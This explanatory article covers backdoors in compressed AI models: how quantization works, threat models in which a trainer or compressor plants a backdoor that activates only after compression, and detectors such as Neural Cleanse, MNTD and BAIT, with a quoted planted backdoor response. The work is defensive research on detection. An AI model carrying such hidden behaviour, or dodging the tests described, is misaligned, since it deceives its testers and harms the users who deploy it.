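# Checking a compressed AI model without seeing how it was trained

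## Model compression, backdoors and the people involved

Model compression makes a trained AI model smaller, so that it takes less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. Many people who run a compressed model on their own machine had no part in training or compressing it. This creates a security problem, because someone who handled the model earlier may have deliberately given it a hidden behaviour. Anyone who wants to check for one usually has little more than the finished files, with no training data and no record of how the model was trained.

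The models are neural networks, which are made up of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes a new list to the next layer. During training, a program adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model produces the outputs the trainer wants, and then the weights stay fixed. A language model that fits on a laptop may have several billion weights. No single weight means much, so a tester cannot look through the file for a suspicious line, as one might with ordinary software.

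### Quantization

Trainers of language models commonly release their weights as 16-bit numbers, which can take about 65,000 different values. Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest member of a much smaller set of evenly spaced values. The spacing between them is the scale, written s, and for a weight w the rule is

rounded weight = s × round(w / s)

where "round" means going to the nearest whole number. Take s = 0.05 and w = 0.237. Dividing gives 4.74, which rounds to 5, and 5 × 0.05 is 0.25. The compressed file holds only the 5, plus a copy of the scale that many weights share. Every other weight between 0.225 and 0.275 also ends up at 0.25, so nobody can work back from the compressed file to the exact original.

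A smaller scale means smaller errors, but it takes more bits to cover the same range. Tian, Suya and colleagues, in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, give a simple way to choose it: subtract the smallest weight from the largest and divide by the number of values available, which is 256 for 8 bits. If the weights span a range of 0.75, the scale comes to about 0.003 and 0.237 turns into 0.2373. With 4 bits there are only sixteen values, and the scale is 0.047, close to that of the example above. (Their full formula also has an offset that shifts the whole numbers up or down. Setting it to zero gives the rule used here.)

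If all the weights shared one scale, a single unusually large weight would stretch it for the rest, so practical formats cut the weights into small blocks and give each block its own scale. The most important format for people running language models at home is GGUF, the single-file format of llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs models on ordinary computers. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) describe how the software produces GGUF's common "k-quant" types by searching for the scale that minimizes each block's total rounding error. A label such as Q4_K_M on a file means roughly "4 bits per weight", though different parts of the model may get more or fewer. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026) lists the model Qwen3.5-9B at 9.5 gigabytes with 8 bits per weight and 5.7 with 4 bits. Nine billion weights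 at 16 bits would take about 18 gigabytes.

The compressor may also need calibration data, which are sample inputs that help decide how to round. Some methods also round the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. These exist only while the model is running, so the compressor runs it on samples and picks scales that fit the resulting activations. According to Tian and colleagues, a common choice is a few thousand samples drawn at random from the original training data. For GGUF files, the compressor can instead run the model over some text and record which weights the model uses most. The search for scales then counts errors on those weights more heavily. This record, called the importance matrix, doesn't take much text to make. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, made one from 100 passages of 512 tokens (words or fragments of words). A different text can lead to different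 scales, and so to a different file from the same source model.

### Pruning, distillation and training again

Pruning removes weights that seem unimportant, usually those closest to zero. Removing individual weights leaves zeros scattered through the grid of weights, and a computer may still need nearly as much computation to process it, so many methods remove whole units instead, which makes the grid smaller. Some tools decide automatically how much to cut from each layer. The user provides the model, some data to measure accuracy on and a target, and the tool searches for a set of cuts that meets the target.

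In distillation, the compressor trains a smaller network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the larger one, the teacher. The student need not contain any of the teacher's weights.

A tester most needs to know whether a compression method involves more training. Rounding a finished model's weights, or deleting the smallest ones, is arithmetic on numbers the trainer has already released, so anyone with the same weights, settings and calibration data can in principle repeat it and check whether they get the same file. Distillation can't be checked this way, because the result depends on a whole training run. The same is true of pruning followed by fine-tuning, which is more training to recover lost accuracy, and of quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. In all these cases, whoever compresses the model chooses data and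 an objective, and so has much the same opportunity to put something into the model as the original trainer had.

### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately puts into a model so that it appears only under a condition they chose. The input pattern that sets it off is called the trigger. Tian and colleagues mention a face-recognition model that works normally on most faces but misidentifies anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses, which are the trigger.

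In a language model, the trigger can be a piece of text. For example, a coding assistant might write sound programs except when a request contains a certain odd phrase, in which case it writes a program with a security hole. A user who does not know the phrase will probably never see this happen. The person who planted the backdoor can trigger it at will by using the phrase, or wait for the phrase to appear in other people's requests.

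Ordinary testing is bad at finding backdoors because it measures how often a model gets typical inputs right, and a backdoored model does well on those. Guessing the trigger is hopeless without some further clue, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows a million billion possible phrases of just three tokens.

A backdoor also differs from damage in that somebody intended it. Rounding always reduces precision, and Patodiya found a few heavily compressed files that hardly worked at all, though the ones Patodiya rebuilt from the original weights were faithful copies.

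Compression also matters because it changes the model. Researchers have built models with a compression-activated backdoor, which is inactive in the full-precision original (the source model) but active in the compressed version. The source model can then pass a test even though the compressed copy that people run misbehaves.

### From the trainer to the user

The four parties involved are the trainer, who trains the source model; the compressor, who makes the smaller copy; the tester, who checks a model for hidden behaviour; and the deployer, who puts it to use. One person or company can hold several of these roles, and who holds which role greatly affects what anyone can check.

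In the scenario that Tian and colleagues describe, a trainer uploads a model to a public repository. The repository's maintainer acts as tester, checks the model for backdoors and accepts it. A developer then downloads the model, compresses it to fit a small device, checks that it is still accurate and ships it. The developer is both compressor and deployer, and the only test for backdoors happens before compression. Tian and colleagues concede that repositories did not commonly run even this test when they wrote.

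Liu and Tsai point out that the compressor of a language model is now usually a third party. For example, the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model for writing code, and published the weights on Hugging Face, the main public repository for such models. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, offers the model at a range of precisions in its own library of ready-made files. A volunteer known as bartowski has also converted it, and so has Qwen itself. A user who downloads one of these files becomes the deployer.

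Patodiya rebuilt four of the low-precision versions in Ollama's library from Qwen's original weights and found that they matched plain rounding with no calibration. The volunteer's files use an importance matrix, and Qwen's own are labeled as using another calibrated method. Someone who wants this model at 2 bits can therefore choose between at least three files with the same model name but different numbers. Ollama did not state on its pages which method had produced its versions, or whether anybody had tested them.

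A publisher's name is a poor guide to where a file came from. Patodiya found that the weights of one file in Ollama's library, a compressed version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, also appeared in three uploads on Hugging Face. Two of those uploads were byte-for-byte identical to the Ollama file, under unrelated names. A cautious user who compared them might have mistaken the match for independent confirmation.

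The chain can be longer still, as with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the models listed in *PRISM* (2026), a paper on how models drift from their originals. Meta trained the underlying Llama model, DeepSeek trained it further on the outputs of its own, much larger R1 model, and bartowski quantized the result. DeepSeek's step was distillation, so DeepSeek counts as both a trainer and a compressor here.

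### How many people run converted files

People who run models locally normally use files converted by third parties, at least for popular models. *PRISM* used third-party conversions for six of the seven models in its list of GGUF files and the trainer's own conversion for the other. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, and the 198 that contained a usable file came from 61 publishers. Their paper and Patodiya's are both preprints, and no other group has yet repeated either survey in full.

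Download records support this. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face's logs up to August 2025 and describe a new layer of intermediaries who quantize, adapt and repackage other people's models. Among models created in the last year of their data, lmstudio-community, an account that publishes converted copies of other organisations' models, had the largest share of downloads at 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek.

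It is harder to say how many machines run these files. Patodiya cites one study that found more than 320,000 self-hosted language-model services reachable from the public internet, 155,423 of them running Ollama, and a second that found Ollama on 152,137 internet addresses. The figures are quoted correctly, but none of them is a count of machines running at one time in 2026.

The larger count comes from *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, by Hou, Han and colleagues. The paper appeared in March 2026, but the count dates from 20 April 2025 and uses data from FOFA, a search engine that indexes devices on the internet. The total of 320,102 covers fifteen tools. Some are general programming tools that can run without a language model, such as Jupyter Notebook, which accounts for 24,531 entries.

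For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran their own scans. Every day from February 2025 to February 2026, they checked the whole of the older (IPv4) address space for machines answering on port 11434, Ollama's default. Their figure of 152,137 addresses is the cumulative total for the year, and 26.4% of those addresses appeared on only one day. An average of 13,254 answered each day, and 16,059 answered on the last day.

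So the two Ollama figures are close only by coincidence. Xu and colleagues recorded their busiest day of the year five days after Hou and colleagues' count, with 16,821 addresses, about a ninth of what the search engine had listed. Part of the gap comes from the choice of port, because Hou and colleagues report only about 32,000 of their services on port 11434. The rest may come from old entries in the search engine's index. The daily scan is the better guide to how many Ollama servers are exposed at any one moment.

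These scans miss ordinary users, though, because a standard installation of Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. The scans find only servers whose owners have opened them to the internet, often by mistake. The number of people who run local models must be much higher than the number of servers found, but none of these studies measures it.

Exposed servers give a fair idea of what people run. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, observed 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days and recorded the precision of the models on them. 4-bit formats made up 72% of what it found and 16-bit formats 19%, and Q4_K_M alone was present on 48% of the hosts. Exposed servers may not be typical of private ones, but operators of both compress models because the full-size versions do not fit in the available memory. SentinelLABS did not record who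 compressed the models.

A tester will therefore often receive a model that one stranger trained and another compressed. Sometimes the tester will also have the source model. What can the tester establish about hidden behaviour in the compressed model, and what will stay unknown however careful the test?

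## What the tester is given and what the trainer keeps

What a tester can establish depends on what the tester is given and which of the other parties might be dishonest. Tian and colleagues proposed one set of assumptions in 2021 and kept it in the 2022 journal version of their paper. Other researchers have since adopted or varied those assumptions.

### A dishonest trainer and a test that comes too early

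A threat model describes what an attacker can do and what everyone else knows. Here the attacker is the trainer, who fully controls the training. The tester runs the best available detection methods on the source model, but can't control or observe how the trainer produced it and doesn't know that anyone will compress it. The deployer compresses the model after the test and checks only its accuracy, as in the repository scenario above. The trainer succeeds if the source model passes the test and the compressed model has a working backdoor.

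In symbols, let f be the source model and f̂ the compressed model. Let x be an ordinary input and y its correct answer. Adding the trigger to x gives x′, and t is the answer that the trainer wants for x′. The trainer's aim is that all of the following hold for every ordinary input:

| | Ordinary input | Same input with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | f(x) = y | f(x′) = y |
| Compressed model | f̂(x) = y | f̂(x′) = t |

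In some of their experiments, Tian and colleagues used models that recognize traffic signs, with a small white square as the trigger. Both the source model and the compressed model would classify a plain stop sign correctly. With the white square added to the picture, the source model would still classify the sign as "stop", but the compressed model would classify it as, say, "speed limit 80". The tester examines only the source model, which is right with or without the square, so even a tester who guessed the trigger would see nothing wrong. The deployer examines the compressed model, but only on ordinary pictures, so nobody tests it on a picture with the square.

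"Every input" is an ideal. In most of their settings, the compressed models gave the trainer's answer on more than 90% of triggered pictures.

Tian and colleagues suggest that a deployer might not test for backdoors because they may not know that compression can activate one, or may lack the computing power to look. For one of the detectors in their experiments, Tian and colleagues had to train 4,096 extra models for each combination of network design and dataset. Someone who compresses a model because memory is short is unlikely to have the computing power for that.

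The condition must be somewhat looser for language models, because a request rarely has one correct answer and the backdoor may not need a trigger in the input. In *ReQOR*, a preprint about repairing such models, Seo, Park and Park (2026) consider the case where quantization is itself the trigger, so the compressed model misbehaves on ordinary requests. In one of their tests on the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an attack meant to make the model comply with harmful requests never succeeded before quantization and succeeded 82% of the time afterwards. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 64.4% to 60.7%. A deployer who measured only MMLU would probably attribute the drop to rounding.

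### What each side holds

The trainer keeps the training data, including any examples that teach the backdoor. The trainer also keeps the objective, the formula that training minimizes, which would reveal a hidden purpose to anyone who read it. The random seeds set the starting weights and the order of the examples, so nobody can repeat the run exactly without them. Intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, could show when a behaviour first appeared. The trainer also knows the trigger and what it does.

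The tester has the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), its finished weights and perhaps some clean data. The amount of clean data varies from paper to paper. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, assumes that the tester always has a trusted set of clean samples that the trainer did not use. The tester can measure accuracy on these samples and use them as a reference for normal behaviour. In *ArcGen* (2025), the tester has none of the training data but knows roughly what it looked like. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) assumes that the tester has no samples at all.

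Some defences assume that the tester has more information. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) assumes that the defender knows the attacker's goal, such as getting the model to comply with harmful requests. Seo and colleagues point out that two earlier defences against compression-activated backdoors, QVec and FlipGuard, choose their settings using feedback such as the attack's success rate. A tester who doesn't know what attack to expect can't measure that, so the published results for these methods may be better than such a tester would get.

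*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) models the difference in knowledge as a game. A referee tosses a coin to decide whether to give the tester a clean model or a backdoored one, and the tester has to say which it is. The tester sees all the weights, can draw on the same kind of data that the trainer used, and may even know the attacker's general method. The attacker keeps only the trigger, the target answer and the random choices made while planting the backdoor secret. Guessing is right half the time, so a detector is useful only if it does better than that. The game is easier than real testing in one respect, because a real tester may not know what method the attacker used or how many of the available models are backdoored.

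Researchers publish their detectors, so the trainer can also run them in private before releasing a model, while the tester can't practice on a trigger that nobody has disclosed. Tian and colleagues assume a weaker trainer, who knows no direct way around the tester's methods and therefore has to hide the backdoor until after the test.

### Defences that need the training run

A tester who sees only the finished model cannot use several types of defence. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes most of them in its survey of attacks on machine learning.

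One family of methods screens the training data, so the defender must have that data. In Activation Clustering, the defender feeds the training examples to the network, records the activations each one produces and groups the examples by their activations. The poisoned examples, which carry the trigger, tend to end up in a group of their own. According to NIST, data screening works better when the attacker has poisoned a fairly large share of the data, and some versions fail if the attacker leaves the labels correct.

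During training, an honest trainer can also watch the loss, which measures how wrong the model is on each example. A trigger is a simple pattern, so the model may learn the examples that contain it unusually fast. But the finished weights don't record which examples the model learned first.

A third approach is to change the training so that poisoned examples do less damage. NIST describes methods that split the training data into separate parts and train a model on each. Each poisoned example can then affect only the model that saw it, so if the models vote on the answer, a few such examples can't overturn a large majority. The defender can use the vote count to prove how many poisoned examples a given answer would withstand.

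These methods all protect an honest trainer from someone else's data. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), for example, gives the defender full control over training and lets the attacker supply only the dataset. In the threat model of Tian and colleagues, the attacker is the trainer, who would also have to run the defence. A trainer could claim to have run it, but the tester would need some way to check the records.

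Tian and colleagues therefore consider only defences that take a trained model and predict whether it contains a backdoor. Such a defence is a function:

verdict = V(weights, architecture, clean data)

where the verdict is "clean" or "backdoored", or else a score between the two. Nothing about the training appears in the brackets. If two trainers, one honest and one not, somehow arrived at exactly the same weights, V would have to treat both models alike. The tester can judge only what the weights do.

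A backdoor is by definition deliberate, but intention is not a property of the weights. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA that began work in 2020, encountered this problem. Its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes "natural Trojans", weaknesses that a model picks up from accidental patterns in its data, such as cows usually standing on grass. An attacker can exploit these much like a planted trigger. A tester who finds a pattern that reliably misleads a model has found a real fault, but may not be able to tell whether anyone put it there.

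TrojAI focused on finished models from the start because many organizations get their models from vendors or public repositories and have little or no information about the training data and process.

### Who is dishonest

Tian and colleagues describe a case with a dishonest trainer and an honest compressor. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), which appeared at about the same time, has the same arrangement, in which a user downloads a model and quantizes it. It also covers attacks other than backdoors, including one that leaves the model completely useless after quantization, though that damage would be easy to notice. Because the trainer doesn't compress the model in this case, the trainer has to predict how others will. This is not very hard for language models, given that one format, Q4_K_M, turned up on nearly half of the servers in the SentinelLABS survey.

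Phan, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *RIBAC*, assume instead that the source model is clean and has passed its test, and that the backdoor is inserted during compression. They consider this realistic because large models tend to come from trusted developers or go through careful checks, while the compression stage gets much less scrutiny. The compressed model then goes straight to users. Even a perfectly accurate test of the source model would miss the backdoor, because only the compressed model contains it.

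An honest developer can end up with a compressed model that contains a backdoor. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who sends a clean model and some calibration data to an outside service, or who runs an open-source quantization tool that somebody has tampered with. The developer tests the compressed model, finds that it performs well and puts it to use. A tester who repeated the compression with the same bad tool might well get the same bad file, so the tester needs a copy of the tool that they have reason to trust.

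Whether the trainer or the compressor is dishonest, a tester can see the same result: the source model answers correctly with and without the trigger, and the compressed model doesn't. A tester who found this could warn people against using the compressed model but couldn't say who was to blame. Re-derivation can narrow it down. If honestly repeating the compression gives exactly the delivered file, the compressor did what they said they did, and suspicion falls on the trainer or on the choice of calibration data.

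Sometimes the party that trains a model also publishes the compressed files, as Qwen does for some of its models. If that party were dishonest, it could put a backdoor only in the compressed file and leave the source model clean. It would not need to predict anyone else's compression settings.

The tester may also receive only the compressed file, which is not rare. Liu and Tsai found that an outsider could get both the source weights and the calibration input for 148 of their 198 popular repositories, so at least one was missing for the other 50. Without the source model, a tester can't compare the two versions or repeat the compression. But the tester does have the same file that users will run, so if compression has activated a backdoor, it is already active during the test.

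### Which checks each level of access permits

People who write about auditing AI systems usually classify access by how much of the system the auditor can inspect. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and look at the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients. Gradients show how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. Outside-the-box access covers material about the system, such as its code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

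Even black-box access varies. In *STEP* (2026), a paper on audio models, the defender sees only the label the model chooses. In *ArcGen*, the defender also sees the model's probability for each label, which is more useful because a model's confidence can shift while its answer stays the same.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit. One of its arguments is that the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. For a compressed model, this is true only if the auditor queries the compressed version that people run. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) calls a mismatch between the certified source model and the deployed model's behaviour an integrity gap.

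Compression involves two sets of weights, the source model's and the compressed model's, and the step that turns the first into the second. The first row of the table covers the tester in Tian and colleagues' threat model, who has only the source model. The next two rows cover a tester who has only the compressed model, and each row after that adds something to the row above it.

| What the tester has | Checks it permits | If the trainer is dishonest | If the compressor is dishonest |
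|---|---|---|---|
| Source model only | Post-hoc detection on the source model; trial compressions | Misses a compression-activated backdoor unless the tester compresses the model too | Gives no evidence about the delivered file |
| Queries to the compressed model | Behaviour tests; trying out possible triggers | Can reveal misbehaviour on the inputs tried | The same |
| Weights of the compressed model | Post-hoc detection using weights, activations and gradients | May find the backdoor, but not who planted it | The same |
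| Source model as well | Comparing the two models' answers; re-derivation with guessed settings | Can show that a behaviour appears only after compression | A match clears the compression step; a mismatch may only mean a wrong guess |
| Compression record as well | Re-derivation with the recorded settings | Adds nothing: honest compression reproduces the backdoor | Can expose an altered file, but not badly chosen calibration data |
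| Training record as well | Screening the data; inspecting checkpoints; repeating parts of the training | Can expose poisoned data, if the record is true and complete | Adds little |

So more access doesn't always help with a given threat. A compression record helps against a dishonest compressor but not a dishonest trainer, as Liu and Tsai point out in their analysis of re-derivation. Such records are also scarce, and none of the 198 repositories recorded everything that Liu and Tsai's protocol requires. A file that matches its record can still be bad. Patodiya found faithful copies that barely worked.

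Short of a full training record, having both models looks most useful because the tester can compare the compressed model with its source, but interpreting the differences may also require models known to be clean. Seo and colleagues fed the same inputs to matching parts of the two models and measured how far the outputs differed. The differences were larger in models with a compression-activated backdoor than in clean ones, and more concentrated in a few directions. They could see this because they had clean models for comparison. The deployer in their threat model has a source model, a compressed copy and some harmless data, but no second source model known to be clean, so the deployer could measure the differences without knowing how large is too large.

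### If the tester knows that compression will follow

In 2021, it was reasonable to assume that someone testing a model from a public repository would not expect compression. That assumption is harder to defend for language models now, when most of those found in surveys of people's servers use 4-bit formats. A tester who expects compression can compress the source model and test the result.

In the first version of their paper, Tian and colleagues called testing the model in its deployed form "a simple defense". They are more cautious in the journal version, because people who compress models often lack the resources to run the test. They suggest that whoever distributes a model should test it under a range of compression settings and publish the list. A deployer who stays within the listed settings would then know that somebody had tested that version.

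The tester's list has to be long because it must cover every widely used compression method, and the trainer needs to guess only one of them. PyTorch, the programming framework Tian and colleagues used, has one 8-bit quantization method for ARM processors, the kind found in phones, and another for the x86 processors found in most PCs. Backdoors aimed at the ARM method did not activate under the x86 one, so a tester who tried only the x86 method would have passed a model that was dangerous on a phone.

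The tester probably doesn't need to try every set of calibration samples that a deployer might choose. The trainer needs a backdoor that activates whichever samples the deployer uses, and a backdoor like that will probably activate with the tester's samples too. When Tian and colleagues quantized their models with calibration pictures quite unlike the training data, the backdoors still worked more than 56% of the time.

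Tian and colleagues also suggest that deployers could use an unusual compression method and change it often, so that no trainer can prepare for it. They have little confidence in this, since a trainer may still make a good guess at the method and new methods are expensive to develop.

A tester who knows about compression can examine the right model but still has to find the backdoor in it. Tian and colleagues tried two detectors, which worked on most of their compressed models. They then built models with a different kind of trigger, and one of the detectors did poorly on these even after compression.

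## Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

Tian and colleagues tried two detectors, Neural Cleanse (2019) and MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection, 2021). Both use post-hoc detection, which means checking for a backdoor using only the finished model. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger, while MNTD learns from examples how backdoored models differ from clean ones. Scanners for language models still rely on versions of these two ideas.

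An ordinary malware scanner can't detect a backdoor in a model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that malware scanners look for programs hidden in a model file that run when someone loads the model, whereas a backdoor is part of the same weights that do the model's normal work and needs no extra program.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse works on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. It assumes that the trigger is a small patch and that the patch sends every picture to one class, or at most a few. A patch that makes a clean model classify every traffic sign as "speed limit 80" has to cover much of the picture, but in a backdoored model a patch about the size of the trigger is enough.

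The tester needs the weights and some clean pictures. For each class t, the tester searches for a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel to replace, and a pattern p, which supplies the new colours. A picture x with the patch on it is then

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p

and the search looks for the m and p that minimize

error(f(x′), t) + λ × size(m)

averaged over the clean pictures. The error is small when the model puts the patched pictures in class t, and λ sets how heavily a large patch counts against the result. The search starts from a random patch, uses gradients to work out which small changes would lower the total, makes them and repeats.

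This gives one patch per class whether or not the model has a backdoor, so the tester has to decide whether any patch is suspiciously small. Neural Cleanse does this with an anomaly index. The tester finds the median patch size and then the distance of each size from that median. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD, and

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

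The constant puts the index on roughly the same scale as a count of standard deviations. A class is suspicious if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

Suppose a model recognizes seven signs and the search returns patches of 21, 88, 92, 97, 101, 105 and 110 pixels (invented figures). The median is 97. The distances from it are 76, 9, 5, 0, 4, 8 and 13, and their median is 8, so the divisor is 1.4826 × 8, or about 11.9. The 21-pixel patch has an index of 76 / 11.9 = 6.4, far above the threshold. The next smallest patch has an index of 0.8. The tester now has a likely target class and a patch to test on new pictures.

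Now suppose the model is clean but one of its signs is easy to imitate, so the smallest patch has 55 pixels instead of 21. The median and the MAD stay the same, so the index is 42 / 11.9 = 3.5 and the tester flags the model. A natural Trojan like this can cause a false alarm. The test can also miss backdoors if an attacker plants a different small trigger for most of the classes, because the median patch would then be small too and nothing would stand out.

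The search also fails if the trigger isn't a patch. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes triggers that slightly warp the whole picture and others that vary from one picture to the next. Later detectors look for a pattern in the network's activations instead. This covers more kinds of trigger, but the people designing the detector still have to guess what a trigger does inside the network.

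### Learning from reference models

MNTD detects backdoored models from their outputs, without searching for a trigger. The tester first trains thousands of reference models for the same task, some clean and some with backdoors whose triggers and target classes are chosen at random. The tester then feeds the same inputs to every reference model and trains a smaller network, the meta-classifier, to predict from the outputs whether a model is clean or backdoored. This training also adjusts the inputs to make the difference as clear as possible. To test a suspect model, the tester feeds it the adjusted inputs, and the meta-classifier turns the outputs into a single score.

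MNTD can check a model for a backdoor without access to its weights, but it needs data and a great deal of computing power. Tian and colleagues had to train 4,096 extra models to use it. A high score doesn't identify the trigger or the target class, so the tester has nothing to follow up. The score is reliable only if the suspect model resembles the reference models in everything except the backdoor.

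Training thousands of large language models to test one is impractical, so researchers have instead trained classifiers on adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a language model without changing the rest of it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites one such study that needed 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each base model. These classifiers can reach an AUC of 1.00. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing. But in another study that Khilar cites, the AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Similarly, Reese and colleagues found in the TrojAI programme that weight analysis was fast and needed little compute but was much less effective on large models.

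Khilar's own method needs no backdoored examples. The tester must have the suspect's weights, the public base model from which somebody fine-tuned it, and about six clean fine-tunes of the same base. The tester subtracts the weights of one clean fine-tune from the suspect's to get a difference ΔW for each layer. For every token k in the vocabulary, the tester then works out how strongly that difference acts on the token:

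salience(k) = |ΔW × x(k)|

Here x(k) is the list of numbers that represents token k when it reaches that layer in the base model. If the fine-tuning trained the model to detect a particular word, that word should have a high salience.

Ranking the tokens by salience alone doesn't work, because any fine-tuning of a given base model affects some tokens more than others. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the rankings from two unrelated clean models. So the method compares each token's salience with the values that the same token gets when the tester subtracts one clean model from another:

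z(k) = (salience(k) − average among clean pairs) / (standard deviation among clean pairs)

The token with the highest z is the suspected trigger word. In one test, the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and the method returned "ledger". For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, it picked out part of the trigger from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. None of Khilar's models had more than half a billion weights, though, and nobody has yet repeated the work.

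### Searching a language model

Neural Cleanse can't simply be run on text. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) give three reasons in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*. First, words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can, so a search can't follow gradients directly. Second, there are too many possible phrases to try them all. Third, some words push a model towards an answer for good reasons. For example, adding "terrible" to a film review should make any model more likely to call it negative.

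Li and colleagues start from a list of promising single tokens and add one token at a time, keeping whatever works best. To exclude words like "terrible", they compare a candidate's activations with those of genuine examples of the target class. *CSO-LLM* (2026) also builds candidates token by token and then looks for a class that stands out, much as Neural Cleanse does.

These methods still need a short list of classes to try, which a chatbot doesn't have because its backdoor could produce any text. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* that a response of seven tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allows 32,000^7 possibilities. When they adapted five existing search methods to look for the trigger and the response together, the average AUC was only about 0.6.

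The BAIT scanner looks for a backdoor's response rather than its trigger. A language model writes one token at a time, each depending on the ones before. If the trainer taught it to give one fixed response to the trigger, the first token of that response may be enough to bring out the rest, even without the trigger. The tester takes 20 ordinary prompts and makes the model begin its answer to each with the same token. BAIT averages the probabilities of the next token over the 20 prompts, picks a likely one, and continues for up to 20 tokens. It tries every possible first token and scores each resulting sequence by the average probability of its tokens. In a clean model, different prompts should lead to different answers, which keeps the averages low. BAIT reports a backdoor if any sequence scores above 0.9.

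In one model used to test BAIT, the planted response was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.17 for "have" and 0.26 for "are". A simple search that always took the most likely token missed the backdoor and produced a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, with a score of 0.37. BAIT therefore looks one step further ahead when several tokens have similar probabilities. After "We have", the probability of "kidnapped" was 0.99, while no word after "We are" got above 0.17, so BAIT chose "have" and found the rest of the response.

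Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. It averaged an AUC of 0.98 on the 122 models in the main comparison. It also perfectly separated backdoored from clean models among 20 larger ones, some with 70 billion weights, but there were only five models of each design. A scan took about 13 minutes on average in the main comparison and roughly an hour or more for the larger models. The tester needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights.

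Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, take a different approach at Microsoft. Their scanner assumes that the model has memorized some of the examples that taught it the backdoor, and tries to get it to repeat them. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its tokens.
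2. Look for pieces of text that keep recurring in the outputs. If the model has leaked its training examples, the trigger should be among them.
3. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measure three things: how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, how uncertain it is about its output, and how likely its usual answer still is. All three tend to be low for a real trigger. The scanner combines them into one score and keeps the ten lowest.
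4. Compare the model's answers with and without each of these ten candidates. If a candidate changes the answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often work too. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The tests covered 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Of these, 41 repeated a fixed phrase when triggered, and the scanner caught 36 of them, or 88%. The other six wrote insecure code when triggered, and the scanner caught five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging but weak evidence that false alarms are rare, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

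Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their own models and got worse results than its developers had. On models based on Llama-3.1-8B, BAIT found 77% of the backdoors and their own scanner found 83%. In its developers' tests, BAIT had caught all 15 backdoored models based on the closely related Llama-3-8B. The scanner's small lead doesn't mean much, since its own developers ran the comparison, but BAIT's lower detection rate suggests that a rate measured on one group's models may not hold for another's.

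Some other methods need access only to the model's outputs. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) compares two of them, repeating the same prompt and feeding each output back in as the next prompt. Across six backdoored models, the better method found a trigger in 2.16% of its attempts and the other in 0.83%. On one model, neither found anything. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a method that takes more work, training the suspect model until it can write out its own trigger.

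### What the tester has to guess

Someone who had watched the training would know what the examples looked like and how the trainer had adjusted the weights. Without that knowledge, every detector has to rely on an assumption instead.

| Method | What the tester needs | What the tester gets | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights, clean pictures | A patch and a target class | The trigger is a small patch, and few classes have one |
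| MNTD | Queries, clean data, thousands of reference models | A score | The reference models resemble the suspect |
| Khilar's method | Weights, the base model, about six clean fine-tunes | A likely trigger word | The clean fine-tunes show what is normal for the suspect |
| BAIT | Token probabilities, 20 prompts | The planted response | The response is always nearly the same |
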